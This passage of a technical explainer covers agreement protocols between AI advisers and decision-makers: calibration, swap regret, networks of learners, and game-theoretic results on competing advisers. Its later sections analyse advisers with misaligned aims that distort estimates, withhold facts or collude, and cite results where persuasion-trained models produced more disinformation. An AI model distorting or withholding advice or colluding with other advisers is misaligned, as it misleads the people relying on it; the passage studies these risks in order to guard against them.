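If drug X is replaced with a drug worth 0.6 to every patient, the condition holds trivially for the new drug, since there is nothing to learn about it. The adviser's list is always 0.6 and 0.5, so the decision-maker learns nothing about the test from it. The decision-maker gives every patient the new drug, although half of them would have got 0.9 from drug Y. The expected regret is 0.15, even though the parties' estimates match exactly for both actions in every case.

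The failure causes regret only because drug Y is sometimes the better choice. If drug Y were worth 0.5 to patients with matching results and 0.1 to the rest, the condition would still fail, but the new drug would always be better and the regret would be zero. Requiring the condition for every action is therefore stricter than necessary. To relax the requirement safely, the decision-maker would have to know in advance which actions could be best given all the information.

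## Guarantees without a common prior or substitutable information

No doctor or language model knows the correct probability distribution over everything the two of them might have seen. Even if they did, exact updating might be too hard to compute. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina and colleagues note that Aaronson's method for approximating these updates takes a number of steps that grows faster than exponentially as the tolerance ε shrinks.

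Their paper replaces the assumption of a common prior with a property that can be checked from a party's past predictions, and proves that parties with this property agree. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds conditions under which such parties also become accurate.

In both papers, the parties face a long series of cases. In each case they take turns giving predictions, then learn the outcome. A prediction is a number, which need not be the expected value given everything the party knows. The cases don't have to resemble each other, and the main results hold even if an adversary picks them.

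### Calibration within a conversation

A party is calibrated if, among cases given the same prediction, the average outcome equals that prediction. Conversation calibration requires that, in every round, among the cases where the other party last said u and this party answered v, the average outcome is v.

Suppose there are 100 patients for whom the adviser said 60% and the decision-maker answered 80%. If the decision-maker is conversation-calibrated, the treatment works for 80 of them. For these patients, the adviser's prediction has a mean squared error of 0.20 and the decision-maker's has 0.16. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the gap between 60% and 80%. The difference always equals the squared gap when the decision-maker's answer is the average outcome in the group.

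Each reply therefore lowers the mean squared error by the mean squared gap between that reply and the message before it. By the same counting argument as for perfect Bayesians, the parties are within ε of each other in all but a fraction δ of cases after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds, which is Aaronson's limit. The final predictions are also at least as accurate, on average, as either party's first predictions.

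Perfect Bayesians are conversation-calibrated, but conversation calibration is a much weaker requirement than Bayesian updating. A Bayesian's predictions are right on average given the whole conversation, while a conversation-calibrated party's predictions only have to be right on average given its reply and the message before it. If the parties round their predictions to ten possible values, six messages can form a million different conversations, but there are only 100 combinations of a reply and the message before it.

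Real parties are at best approximately calibrated. Collina and colleagues measure the shortfall by how far the predictions would have to move to be perfectly calibrated. If the shortfall is small enough, the limit becomes 2/(ε²δ) rounds. They also show how to make any model conversation-calibrated. The model's prediction opens the conversation, and a separate calibration procedure then handles each combination of round and range of the other party's last prediction. Over T cases, one such procedure's predictions are at most 2√T + 1 away from perfect calibration in total, or about 0.02 per case when T is 10,000. But the conversation divides the cases among many procedures, so the number of cases needed grows as 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion when ε and δ are 0.1, before including the constants.

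Calibration doesn't require a party to use what it knows. If a treatment works half the time, two parties who always say 50% are perfectly conversation-calibrated and agree immediately, whatever their tests show. After the opening prediction, even the conversion procedure uses only the other party's messages and past outcomes, not the facts of the case.

### Agreement among several parties

With more parties, we could require each one to be calibrated given the last predictions of all the others together, but the number of combinations of predictions would grow exponentially with the number of parties. Collina and colleagues avoid this by giving one party a central role. The central party must be calibrated given each other party's last prediction separately, and the others need only be calibrated given the central party's. Once everyone is within ε/2 of the central party, any two parties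 are within ε of each other.

Convergence is slower because different parties may disagree in different cases. If someone disagrees with the central party in a fraction δ of cases, we can be sure only that one of the n parties does so in about a fraction δ/n of all cases. That party's reply lowers the mean squared error by at least ε²δ/(4n).

The formal theorem limits the conversation to about 4n/(ε²δ) messages, but the proof establishes the gain behind that limit only once per cycle in which all n parties speak. The proof therefore supports a limit of about 4n/(ε²δ) cycles, or 4n²/(ε²δ) messages. For five parties, with ε and δ both equal to 0.1, this is 20,000 cycles, or 100,000 messages.

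### Swap regret and weak learning

To get accuracy as well as agreement, each party has to make good use of its own information. Collina and colleagues define good use by comparison with a class of models, such as all linear functions of the facts the party can see. A party has no swap regret if, for every value v, no model in its class would have had a lower squared error than v on the cases where the party predicted v. The class includes every constant prediction, so a party without swap regret is also calibrated.

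A weaker standard, external regret, compares the party's error with each model's over all cases at once. Both standards measure squared error relative to a class of models, not lost utility.

The parties must have no swap regret in any round, even when we group the cases by the other party's last message. Collina and colleagues show how to turn a learning method with low external regret into one that approximately meets this standard. The resulting method runs efficiently for linear functions.

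A joint model uses both parties' facts. The weak-learning condition requires that, on any distribution of cases where some joint model has a lower squared error than the best constant guess, some one-sided model, using only one party's facts, also does better than that guess, though perhaps only slightly. The paper's quantitative version requires a one-sided improvement of at least w(γ) whenever the joint improvement is at least γ, where w is an increasing function.

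### From agreement to accuracy

The argument is simplest when there is no swap regret at all and the parties come to match exactly.

1. Both parties are conversation-calibrated, so in a long enough conversation there is a round where the reply matches the message before it.
2. The matching predictions form one list that belongs to both parties. Among the cases with a given prediction v, neither the adviser's models nor the decision-maker's can improve on v.
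3. By calibration, v is also the average outcome in this group, and so the best constant guess. No one-sided model beats it there, so by the weak-learning condition no joint model does either.
4. This is true for every v. A joint model's total squared error is the sum of its errors in the separate groups, so no joint model beats the list as a whole.
5. Later messages can't raise the mean squared error, so the final predictions are also at least as accurate as the best joint model.

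In practice the parties only come close to agreement, and they may do so in different rounds for different cases. A list that combined predictions from different rounds might have swap regret even if each round had none. The parties therefore continue for a fixed number of rounds, K, in every case. In at least one round, the reply differs from the previous message by more than ε in at most about 1/(2Kε²) of cases. The argument uses the predictions from that round.

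### Linear functions

A linear function of both parties' facts is a sum f + h, where f depends on the adviser's facts and h on the decision-maker's. Suppose that, apart from a constant, neither f nor h ever exceeds C in absolute value, and that f + h beats the best constant guess by γ.

Write Z for the outcome minus its average, and S for the sum minus the same number. The improvement over the constant is 2E[SZ] − E[S²], so E[SZ] is at least γ/2. Since S is made of two parts and a constant, one of the parts has an average product with Z of at least γ/4. Multiply that part by a small number α and add the average outcome. The result is a one-sided model that beats the constant by at least

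αγ/2 − α²C².

Setting α to γ/(4C²) makes this γ²/(16C²). Linear functions therefore satisfy the weak-learning condition, although the one-sided improvement may be much smaller than the joint one.

An example from *Collaborative Prediction*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, shows how the conversation helps. The outcome and some background noise are each 0 or 1, like two fair coins. The adviser measures the noise, and the decision-maker's instrument shows the outcome plus the noise. Subtracting the noise from the reading gives the outcome, so the best joint linear model makes no errors.

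| Noise | Outcome | Decision-maker's reading | Adviser's opening prediction | Decision-maker's reply | Adviser's next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The adviser can't learn anything about the outcome from the noise alone. But when the decision-maker replies 0.5, the adviser can infer that the reading is 1, so the outcome is 1 minus the noise. The mean squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.125 and then to zero. The signals are complements, because the noise measurement doesn't reduce the error by itself but reduces it by 0.125 for someone who has the reading. The theorem of Frongillo and colleagues therefore doesn't cover this case.

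The guarantee for linear functions against an adversary is extremely weak numerically. Its bound on the excess squared error per case shrinks with the 56th root of the number of cases, so halving the bound takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ times as many cases.

A more direct argument gives a much better limit for sums. It relies on the fact that the error of a least-squares regression, multiplied by any of the inputs or by the prediction, averages to zero. The errors of a perfect Bayesian have the same property. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (Kearns, Roth and Ryu, 2025) uses this property of regression for larger groups of learners.

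Let A and D be the parties' predictions, with mean squared gap g, and let f + h be the best sum. Then

E[(Y − D)²] − E[(Y − f − h)²] ≤ 2E[(Y − D)(f + h − D)]

= 2E[(Y − D)f] = 2E[(A − D)f] ≤ 2C√g.

The first line leaves out a squared term that could only lower the left side. In the second line, h and D drop out because they depend only on what the decision-maker knows. We can then replace Y with A because the average product of the adviser's error and f is zero.

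If C is 1/2 and the parties typically differ by one percentage point, the decision-maker's mean squared error is within 0.01 of the best sum's. The cube-root theorem, with its published constant, guarantees nothing for a difference of that size. The 0.01 limit also holds without a substitutes condition, and the decision-maker can check the regression property against past outcomes.

### What the guarantee compares with

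These results compare the parties with the best joint model in a chosen class, which may be far less accurate than the pooled estimate. If the cases come from a fixed distribution, the identity for squared errors connects the two. Let X be the final prediction, H the best joint model in the class and P the pooled estimate. The part of the squared error that nobody can avoid is the same for X and H, so

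E[(P − X)²] ≤ E[(P − H)²] + the excess squared error of X over H.

In the example of the two medical tests, the pooled estimate is a sum, so the first term on the right is zero and the guarantee limits the estimation error directly.

For the exclusive-or of two coins, the best linear function is the constant 1/2, so the first term is 0.25. Two parties who always say 1/2 meet the benchmark, even though each is off by 0.5 every time.

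If we add products of the two parties' facts to the class, it will contain a perfect predictor of the exclusive-or. Collina and colleagues show that this breaks the weak-learning condition, because no model that uses only one party's facts beats a constant. Enlarging the class makes the benchmark more demanding, but it can also remove the reason to expect the parties to reach it.

### Why the requirements are hard to relax

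In the noise example, the adviser's first prediction is always 0.5, so no formula that combines it with the decision-maker's first prediction can get the mean squared error below 0.125, while a joint linear model makes no errors. Averaging or reweighting the parties' first predictions therefore can't replace a conversation, even when every relevant relationship is linear.

The weak-learning condition is also necessary for this guarantee. If it fails, there is a distribution of cases where some joint model beats the best constant but no one-sided model does. Both parties can then predict that constant every time, with no swap regret and perfect agreement, and still do worse than the joint model. They might do better by sharing their facts directly.

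Low external regret doesn't guarantee that an adviser and a decision-maker who agree will predict as well as the best linear model that uses both parties' information. Suppose a machine runs only if two components are both sound, and each is sound half the time, independently of the other. The adviser has inspected one component and the decision-maker the other. If both predict 1/2 when the adviser's component is sound and 0 when it isn't, their mean squared error is 1/8. This equals the best that a linear model can do with either inspection alone, so neither has external regret. The best linear model with both inspections has an error of 1/16.

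Swap regret reveals the problem because, in the cases where the parties predict 1/2, the machine runs exactly when the decision-maker's part is sound. A model based on inspecting that part would therefore make no errors in those cases.

Collina and colleagues also prove that weak learning is strictly weaker than a version of the substitutes condition for classes of models. This version requires that, on every distribution, the improvement from both parties' facts together is at most the sum of the improvements from each party's facts alone. One party's facts must then give at least half the joint improvement, so weak learning holds with w(γ) = γ/2.

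Linear functions don't satisfy this version of the substitutes condition. Suppose the outcome is −1 or 1, the adviser measures noise, and the decision-maker's instrument shows the same noise plus a signal one tenth its size. If the absolute values of the weights can sum to at most 1, the best joint model improves on a constant by 0.0975, but the best one-sided model improves on it by only 0.0099. As the signal gets fainter, the one-sided improvement shrinks in proportion to the square of the joint improvement, so no general guarantee for linear functions can be better than a constant times γ².

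The rectangle substitutes condition differs in that it applies to a single prior rather than every distribution. The halving argument still works in each rectangle, where one party's signal must be worth at least half as much as both signals together.

### Exchanging only recommended actions

Sorting cases by prediction becomes impractical when each prediction covers many quantities. With 20 quantities and ten possible values for each, there would be 10²⁰ groups. The parties can instead exchange recommended actions and sort the cases by those.

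A party is decision-calibrated if, among the cases where it recommends a given action, its average prediction of each quantity equals the average outcome. If utility is linear in these quantities, as expected utility is in probabilities, the party's estimates of every action's utility are also right on average in those cases. The conversation version also groups cases by the other party's last recommendation, so ten actions give only 100 groups per round.

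This is enough for the parties to agree on actions. To show that the actions are also good, Collina and colleagues compare them with a class of policies, which are rules for choosing an action from the facts. The predictions must be right on average within each group of cases for which a one-sided policy recommends the same action. The weak-learning condition now requires that if some joint policy beats the best fixed action on a set of cases, some one-sided policy does too. Given enough rounds and a long enough record, the final actions are nearly as good on average as those of the best joint policy.

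This version of the condition can fail even when the condition for predictions holds. That failure explains why, in the earlier example with two medical tests where waiting is worth 0.2, parties who exchange only recommendations always treat. Waiting whenever one particular test is bad has an expected utility of 0.475, compared with 0.5 for always treating. No policy based on only one test beats always treating, although a policy based on both does.

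### Bayesians with any common prior

The results also give a new theorem about perfect Bayesians, who have a correct prior and therefore no expected swap regret against any class of models. To apply the theorem to a single conversation, Collina and colleagues imagine a long series of independent cases drawn from the prior. These conversations all have the same distribution, so the average error over the series equals the expected error in one conversation.

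Two Bayesians who talk for K rounds therefore have a mean squared error within a constant times C/K^(1/6) of that of the best linear function of their combined facts. This holds for any prior, as long as it is correct and they share it. Frongillo and colleagues need the substitutes condition, but it lets them use the pooled estimate itself as the benchmark.

The direct argument for sums improves this rate. Over K messages, the mean squared gaps between successive estimates add up to at most 0.25, so at least one gap is no larger than 0.25/(K − 1). The excess error is then at most C/√(K − 1), and further messages can't increase it. If C is 1/2, about 2,500 messages bring the Bayesians' error within 0.01 of the best sum's error, while the constants in the published proof would require about 10¹⁸ messages.

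### Networks of learners

A decision-maker with many advisers must choose who sees whose answers. Kearns and colleagues study learners that each act once, in a fixed order. Each learner sees some of the facts and the predictions of certain earlier learners, fits a regression to both, and passes on only its own prediction. A conversation between two parties resembles a chain of such learners that alternate between two sets of facts.

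Along a chain, the mean squared error never rises. It can't keep falling by large amounts, so a long chain must contain a stretch where the error hardly changes and neighbouring predictions nearly match. Each learner's errors are uncorrelated with the facts it sees. Because the predictions in the stretch are almost the same, their errors are nearly uncorrelated with all the facts that anyone in the stretch sees. The errors of a regression on all those facts together would also be uncorrelated with them, so the learners' predictions must be nearly as good as the regression's.

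If every M consecutive learners together see all the facts, the last of D learners has an excess error of at most a constant times M/√D. In the worst case, the excess is at least a constant times M/D. Making the chain four times as long therefore halves the upper bound. Even with a better analysis, halving the bound would require a chain at least about twice as long.

Adding learners without lengthening the chains may not help. For any D, Kearns and colleagues construct a problem in which the outcome is an exact linear function of D + 1 facts. If each learner sees one fact and no chain has more than D learners, every learner has a mean squared error of at least 1/(D + 1), however many learners there are. A decision-maker who combines the first answers of a hundred advisers has only a short chain, so this bound applies even if the advisers together know everything relevant.

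That is a worst case, but in experiments on two real datasets, the learners approached the best model's accuracy quickly as the chains grew longer. A learner's accuracy was also strongly related to the number of learners whose predictions fed into it, which the worst-case theory doesn't explain.

In later work, Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (*Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation*, 2026) study when a network can match the best model exactly. They show that if each learner sees only one earlier prediction and there are at least three facts, no finite depth is enough for every distribution. If each learner sees two, a network can match the best model exactly even if its designer doesn't know the distribution. The number of learners needed grows with the square of the number of facts, with a very large constant. *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation*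 (2026) also describes a version for yes/no outcomes, in which the learners pass on log-odds instead of probabilities.

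## Advisers with aims of their own

A drug company that builds or sponsors an AI adviser may want doctors to prescribe its products. The adviser could then distort its estimates or leave facts out, and none of the earlier guarantees would apply, because they all assume honest reports. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues drop this assumption for the advisers and ask whether competition between them can protect the decision-maker.

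Each adviser now has its own utility function, which depends on the state of the world and the decision-maker's action. "Adviser" here covers both the model and whoever shaped its aims. Those aims may come from a company's commercial interests, or from training that failed to give the model the goals its developer intended. All the advisers have the same signal, and the decision-maker has a different one.

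Each adviser first commits to a conversation rule, which determines what the adviser says given its signal and the conversation so far. In practice, this would mean releasing a model with fixed weights. The decision-maker knows every rule, talks to each adviser separately about the case at hand, and then acts.

The decision-maker's behaviour is fixed. They honestly report the expected utility of every action in each message, then choose by quantal response, a model of imperfect choice from behavioural economics. This is the softmax rule mentioned earlier, in which the probability of choosing action a is proportional to exp(λD(a)), where D(a) is the decision-maker's estimate for a and λ sets how strongly they favour actions with higher estimates.

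The paper's results limit how badly the decision-maker can do in any Nash equilibrium, where no adviser could gain by changing its rule while the others kept theirs.

### Market alignment

The main assumption is that the advisers' aims, suitably averaged, come close to the decision-maker's. Write u for the decision-maker's utility and U₁, …, U_k for the advisers'. The advisers satisfy market alignment with error ε if there are non-negative weights w₁, …, w_k that sum to 1, and a constant c, such that

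|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every state y. No single adviser has to be close to the decision-maker.

The paper's example is a doctor who consults AI advisers from rival drug makers. Each adviser prefers better treatments, other things being equal, but also favours its own company's drug. Suppose there are two makers, and each gains 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its drug and loses 0.2 when the doctor prescribes the rival's. For one patient, the utilities might be:

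| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Adviser from maker A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Adviser from maker B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two advisers | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The biases cancel, so ε is zero even though maker A's adviser prefers the worse drug. The doctor doesn't need to know the weights or average anything, because the weights appear only in the proof.

Market alignment could also arise from failed attempts to build an aligned model. If each adviser's utility equals the decision-maker's plus independent errors that average to zero, the errors mostly cancel in a large group. With ten actions and 100 states, 530 advisers are enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability.

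### Why an adviser would switch to honesty

Suppose the advisers' rules lead the doctor to prescribe drug A to the patient in the table. Maker B's adviser then gets 0.3, but would get 0.8 with a rule that disclosed to the doctor that drug B was better, so the rules are not in equilibrium.

The general argument has four steps.

1. Take any equilibrium and imagine that one adviser switches to honest conversation, exchanging lists of expected utilities with the decision-maker. The two come to agree, and the substitutes condition then puts the decision-maker's estimates within some small distance t of the pooled estimates.
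2. The same would happen if a different adviser switched. The decision-maker's estimates in the two scenarios differ by at most 2t, so they choose each action with nearly the same probability whoever switches.
3. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching. Each adviser's expected utility is therefore at least what it would get after its own switch.
4. Average these inequalities using the market-alignment weights. The outcomes after the different switches are nearly the same, so the weighted average of the advisers' utilities tracks the decision-maker's utility on both sides, up to ε and the constant c, which cancels.

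The decision-maker's expected utility in equilibrium is therefore at least what they would get with one honest adviser, minus 2ε and a small amount for the differences in step 2.

Quantal response keeps those differences small. Suppose two drugs look almost equally good, and a change of adviser moves the comparison from 0.001 in favour of drug A to 0.001 in favour of drug B. A doctor who always took the top-rated action would switch completely from drug A to drug B. The switch would hardly affect the doctor, but it would affect the drug makers, and step 4 would no longer work. Under quantal response with λ at 100, the probability of choosing drug A falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%.

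### The terms in Theorem 5

Theorem 5, the paper's main result for this game, combines the argument with the earlier bounds on conversation. Write OPT for the first-best utility, which the decision-maker would get with all the signals, and m for the number of actions. If the substitutes condition holds for every action, then in every equilibrium the decision-maker's expected utility is at least

OPT − 2ε − [2(10ζ^(1/3) + δ) + exp(40λζ^(1/3)) − 1 + δ] − ln(m)/λ.

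As before, ζ is how close the estimates get in an honest conversation, and δ is the probability that they fail to get that close. There are three sources of loss:

- The alignment error, 2ε, reflects how far the advisers' averaged aims are from the decision-maker's.
- The estimation error is the part in square brackets. Its first term covers the regret from acting on the estimates that an honest conversation would produce. The rest covers the difference it makes which adviser switches.
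- The quantal gap, ln(m)/λ, is the cost of not always choosing the action with the highest estimate.

A larger λ reduces the quantal gap but makes the exponential term grow quickly. With ten actions, λ = 100 and δ = 1%, the published formulas require about 10³¹ rounds of conversation before the exponential term minus 1 falls to 0.1.

The formula also relies on the case-by-case error bound that fails in general. But under the substitutes condition, any honest adviser's first exact list gives the decision-maker all the pooled estimates. The estimation term then disappears, leaving a regret of at most 2ε + ln(m)/λ. With ten actions, λ = 100 and ε = 0.02, this is about 0.063. The decision-maker can also make λ as large as they like, because exact estimates leave no differences for a steep choice rule to magnify.

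### Where agreement enters

The agreement in this proof is between the decision-maker and one hypothetical honest adviser. That adviser's switch need not happen, but the others have to account for the possibility. In equilibrium, the actual advisers may say different things, and some may say nothing useful.

The advisers all have the same signal, so five matching answers contain no more evidence than one honest answer. Adding advisers helps only if their aims allow a weighted average of the advisers' utilities to match the decision-maker's utility more closely, which lowers ε.

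Even the hypothetical conversation doesn't always require agreement. Collina and colleagues also consider a case in which the decision-maker responds optimally to the advisers' rules and the advisers' messages can contain everything they know. An honest adviser could then disclose its signal. The decision-maker's regret is at most 2ε in every equilibrium, even without the substitutes condition. The condition matters when the honest adviser would report estimates rather than facts.

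### Choosing one adviser after a trial

In another version of the game, the decision-maker evaluates all the rules in advance, picks the adviser that offers the highest expected utility, and talks only to that one. An employer that signs a contract with one AI company after a trial period does something similar. The other advisers still have a stake in the result. For example, a drug maker whose adviser loses the contract still wants doctors to prescribe its drug.

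Theorem 6 shows that, in every equilibrium of this game, the decision-maker's expected utility is within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide. If it were lower, any adviser could win the decision-maker over by offering the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The decision-maker would then hear from nobody else, so the outcome would be exactly the same whoever made the offer. In the first version of the game, the proof needed the substitutes condition to show that the outcomes were nearly the same, but here that follows from the rules.

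The guarantee covers complementary signals, such as the two coins whose exclusive-or determines the outcome. If messages can reveal the adviser's coin, the decision-maker learns the outcome. But the benchmark is only the best that an aligned adviser could do in the available format, so if that format is too narrow to convey what matters, the decision-maker can remain far below the first-best utility even when the guarantee holds.

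Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, had found a similar effect of choosing one adviser. In their model, the decision-maker gets the full benefit of the advisers' information in every equilibrium if the advisers are even slightly uncertain about each other's preferences. Collina and colleagues assume market alignment instead of this uncertainty.

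### Experiments on market alignment

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted average of AI models can match a person's judgments better than any one model. The first test used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to answer as an everyday person, scored the scenarios, and these scores served as the decision-maker's utilities. Another model reworded the prompt in 100 ways, and each rewording produced one adviser. The second test used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. The decision-maker's utilities were average human ratings, and the advisers came from 100 versions of a prompt to rate films as an average viewer.

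The researchers fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest. With weights that sum to 1, the mean squared error was about 52% lower than the best single adviser's on ETHICS and 71% lower on MovieLens. With non-negative weights that could have any sum, the reduction was still 52% on ETHICS but rose to 75% on MovieLens. Root-mean-square error is more relevant because ε is measured in units of utility, not squared utility. It was about 31% lower on ETHICS and 46% to 50% lower on MovieLens.

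A plain average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single adviser. If the advisers' errors were independent and averaged to zero, a plain average of 100 advisers would do well, so this result counts against that assumption. The weights have to correct for errors that many advisers share.

The ETHICS test was also easy, because the decision-maker and the advisers were the same model with slightly different prompts. The results were similar when the advisers had more distinct outlooks, such as a utilitarian or a legal analyst for ETHICS and fans of particular genres for MovieLens. In a comparison using opinion surveys, a weighted combination of nine language models' answers again came closer to individual people's answers than any one model's did.

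These tests measure average error, but the definition limits the error for the worst action and state. They also involve no private signals or conversation, so they are evidence about market alignment but not about the substitutes condition.

In separate simulations, Collina and colleagues computed equilibria of the selection game for markets of up to six advisers. The decision-maker's lowest equilibrium utility was never below OPT − 2ε, as the theorem guarantees. In some cases it equaled this limit, so the bound can't be improved in general. Adding a second adviser usually raised the decision-maker's utility considerably.

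### An interest that all advisers share

Averaging can't remove a bias that every adviser has. Suppose each drug maker gains 0.2 when the doctor prescribes its own drug, and nothing when the doctor prescribes a rival's drug or waits. With two makers, the average bonus is 0.1 for either drug and zero for waiting, and no choice of weights gets ε below 0.05.

Such a bias can keep useful information from the doctor. Suppose half of all patients need a drug, the two drugs work equally well, and a doctor who sees no reason to wait picks one at random.

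| | Patient needs a drug | Patient doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's utility from either drug | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Doctor's utility from waiting | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Each maker's average utility from a prescription | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Each maker's utility from waiting | 0.3 | 0.55 |

The advisers know which patients need a drug and the doctor doesn't. Without advice, the doctor always prescribes. Neither adviser wants to reveal that a patient would do better without a drug, so both staying silent is an equilibrium. The doctor's expected regret is then 0.025, within the theorem's limit of 0.1. Adding more drug makers would divide the bonus into smaller shares, but adding an adviser that doesn't profit from drug sales could let the doctor learn directly which patients need a drug.

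### Commitment and correct evaluation

The decision-maker has to know each adviser's rule. An adviser that switches to honesty gains nothing if the decision-maker doesn't notice and keeps discounting its reports. The rule must also stay fixed, or an adviser could behave well during the trial and change once it had the contract. Collina and colleagues argue that fixed weights make commitment to a rule a reasonable assumption for current models, but acknowledge that the assumption may become less reasonable as AI agents keep more memory and adapt over time.

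Competition can have the opposite effect if advisers win by seeming helpful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models on feedback from simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models became better at winning over these audiences, but the rate of harmful content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The largest increase was in the share of social media posts with disinformation, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

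El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches from one model before and after training. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, although the share of pitches that misrepresented products rose slightly after training, from 2.3% to 2.6%. The selection theorem assumes that the decision-maker picks the adviser that would lead to the best decisions, which requires comparing the advisers' results, not just how convincing they are.

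### Collusion and advisers who ignore each other

In a Nash equilibrium, no adviser can gain by acting alone, but a group of advisers might still gain by acting together. Suppose the decision-maker's utility is 0.9 times the first adviser's plus 0.1 times the second's. For a certain patient, choosing waiting over treatment raises the first adviser's utility by 0.1 and lowers the second's by 0.3, so it raises the decision-maker's by 0.06. Acting alone, the first adviser would reveal that waiting is better. But the second could pay the first the equivalent of 0.2 to stay silent, and both would gain.

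Such a deal can't hurt the decision-maker if market alignment holds exactly with equal weights, as it does for the two drug makers in the first table. A deal with side payments is worth making only if it raises the advisers' total utility, and with equal weights, any deal that does so also raises the decision-maker's utility.

Market alignment isn't enough if the advisers don't respond to each other. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer about a defendant who is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor always wants a conviction and the lawyer always wants an acquittal, but each values a favourable verdict more when it is correct. Their utilities add up to the judge's.

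A prosecutor who ignores the lawyer has no reason to reveal anything, because the judge would convict anyway. The lawyer reports "innocent" for all innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones. Defendants reported innocent are then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge, who acquits in a tie, acquits them all. The judge reaches the right verdict in 2/3 of cases, no more often than by convicting everyone. A prosecutor who took the lawyer's reports into account would gain by revealing who was guilty.

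### Different information and many decision-makers

Economists had already studied whether competition makes informed parties reveal more. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) considers two companies that each sell a drug with a 20% chance of working well. Each company can reveal only whether its own drug works well. Half of the customers always buy the drug that seems better, and the other half buy it only if it has more than a 50% chance of working well. The table shows each company's share of customers.

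| | Company 2 silent | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 silent | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, because revealing information usually sends the customers who always buy to its rival. If they colluded, both would reveal it, so competition leaves customers with less information.

Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that collusion can never be more informative than competition, whatever the parties want, if and only if each party could bring about any possible more informative outcome on its own. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) finds that more competition tends to increase the information revealed when every party can choose any signal.

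Collina and colleagues avoid the companies' problem by giving all their advisers the same signal, so any one of them could disclose everything. In a follow-up, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), the advisers may have different signals. The guarantee then compares the decision-maker only with an aligned adviser who has only the information common to all of them. If each drug maker has data only about its own drug, they may have no information in common, and the guarantee would then be empty. Yet a decision-maker has most reason to consult several advisers when they have different information.

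The follow-up also considers many decision-makers with different preferences. If each adviser can use a separate rule for each person, competition still protects everyone under a version of market alignment. But if an adviser must use one public rule for everyone, as with a model that anyone can download, there may be an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything. In the paper's example, each of two advisers wants one person to be informed but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. Since any disclosure reaches both, the advisers stay silent.

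Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that when advisers have directly opposed interests, the decision-maker learns the state in every equilibrium exactly when the advisers' utilities satisfy a condition they call global nonlinearity. According to Collina and colleagues, an ordinary decision problem can meet this condition only if every state has a different best action. Market alignment doesn't have this limitation, because the decision-maker only needs to learn which action is best, not the exact state.

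### One adviser who may be misaligned

A decision-maker may have only one adviser, or may not know the advisers' aims. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) analyses an adviser that reports its beliefs truthfully with a known probability and could otherwise say anything. The decision-maker tries to maximise the expected utility they can guarantee, however the misaligned adviser behaves.

They show that the best policy is to set a "trust region" of beliefs. If the adviser's report is inside the region, the decision-maker accepts it and combines it with their own signal in the usual way. If it is outside, the decision-maker replaces it with the closest belief on the region's boundary, where "closest" depends on what is at stake in the decision. This limits the damage a misaligned adviser can do with an extreme report.

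Suppose the decision-maker has to estimate the probability of a yes/no outcome under squared error and has no signal of their own. If a truthful adviser's reports would be spread evenly from 0% to 100%, Dworczak and Smolin's equations give these trust regions:

| Probability that the adviser is truthful | Reports to accept as they are |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | none (always estimate 50%) |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
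| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Even with an adviser that is truthful 99% of the time, the decision-maker should treat a report of 98% as 92%.

This approach requires the decision-maker to know how likely the adviser is to be truthful and how its honest reports would be distributed, but it doesn't require market alignment, competition or knowledge of the adviser's aims. The policy protects only against the worst case, so it may discard good advice if the misaligned adviser's aims are milder.

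When there are only two possible states, such as yes and no, an adviser that is truthful less than half the time has no guaranteed value, because a misaligned one can lie often enough to cancel out its truthful reports. With more states, this can be harder. Suppose a patient has one of ten equally likely infections and the adviser knows which. If the adviser is truthful 20% of the time, the infection it names has a 20% chance of being correct even if it always lies otherwise, compared with 10% for a random guess. Dworczak and Smolin prove that, with N possible states, advice has guaranteed value when the probability of truthfulness is above a threshold between 1/N and 1/2, which depends on what the adviser knows.

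## Learning from experts who agree when the right answers are unknown

To set a trust region, the decision-maker has to know how often an adviser is truthful. The usual way to measure an adviser's reliability is to compare past answers with outcomes, but outcomes may arrive late or never. A hospital, for example, may never find out what most of its scans really showed. But if two advisers have read the same scans, the hospital can count how often they differ and, under some conditions, work out from that how often they are wrong.

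This section concerns an adviser's error rate, the share of cases in which its answer is wrong. Unlike the estimation error, the error rate compares the adviser's answers with the actual outcomes. A case is labelled if someone knows the right answer, and unlabelled otherwise.

### Two advisers who answer yes or no

Two answers to a yes/no question differ exactly when one of them is wrong. Let e₁ and e₂ be the advisers' error rates, and let b be the share of cases in which both are wrong. The disagreement rate is then

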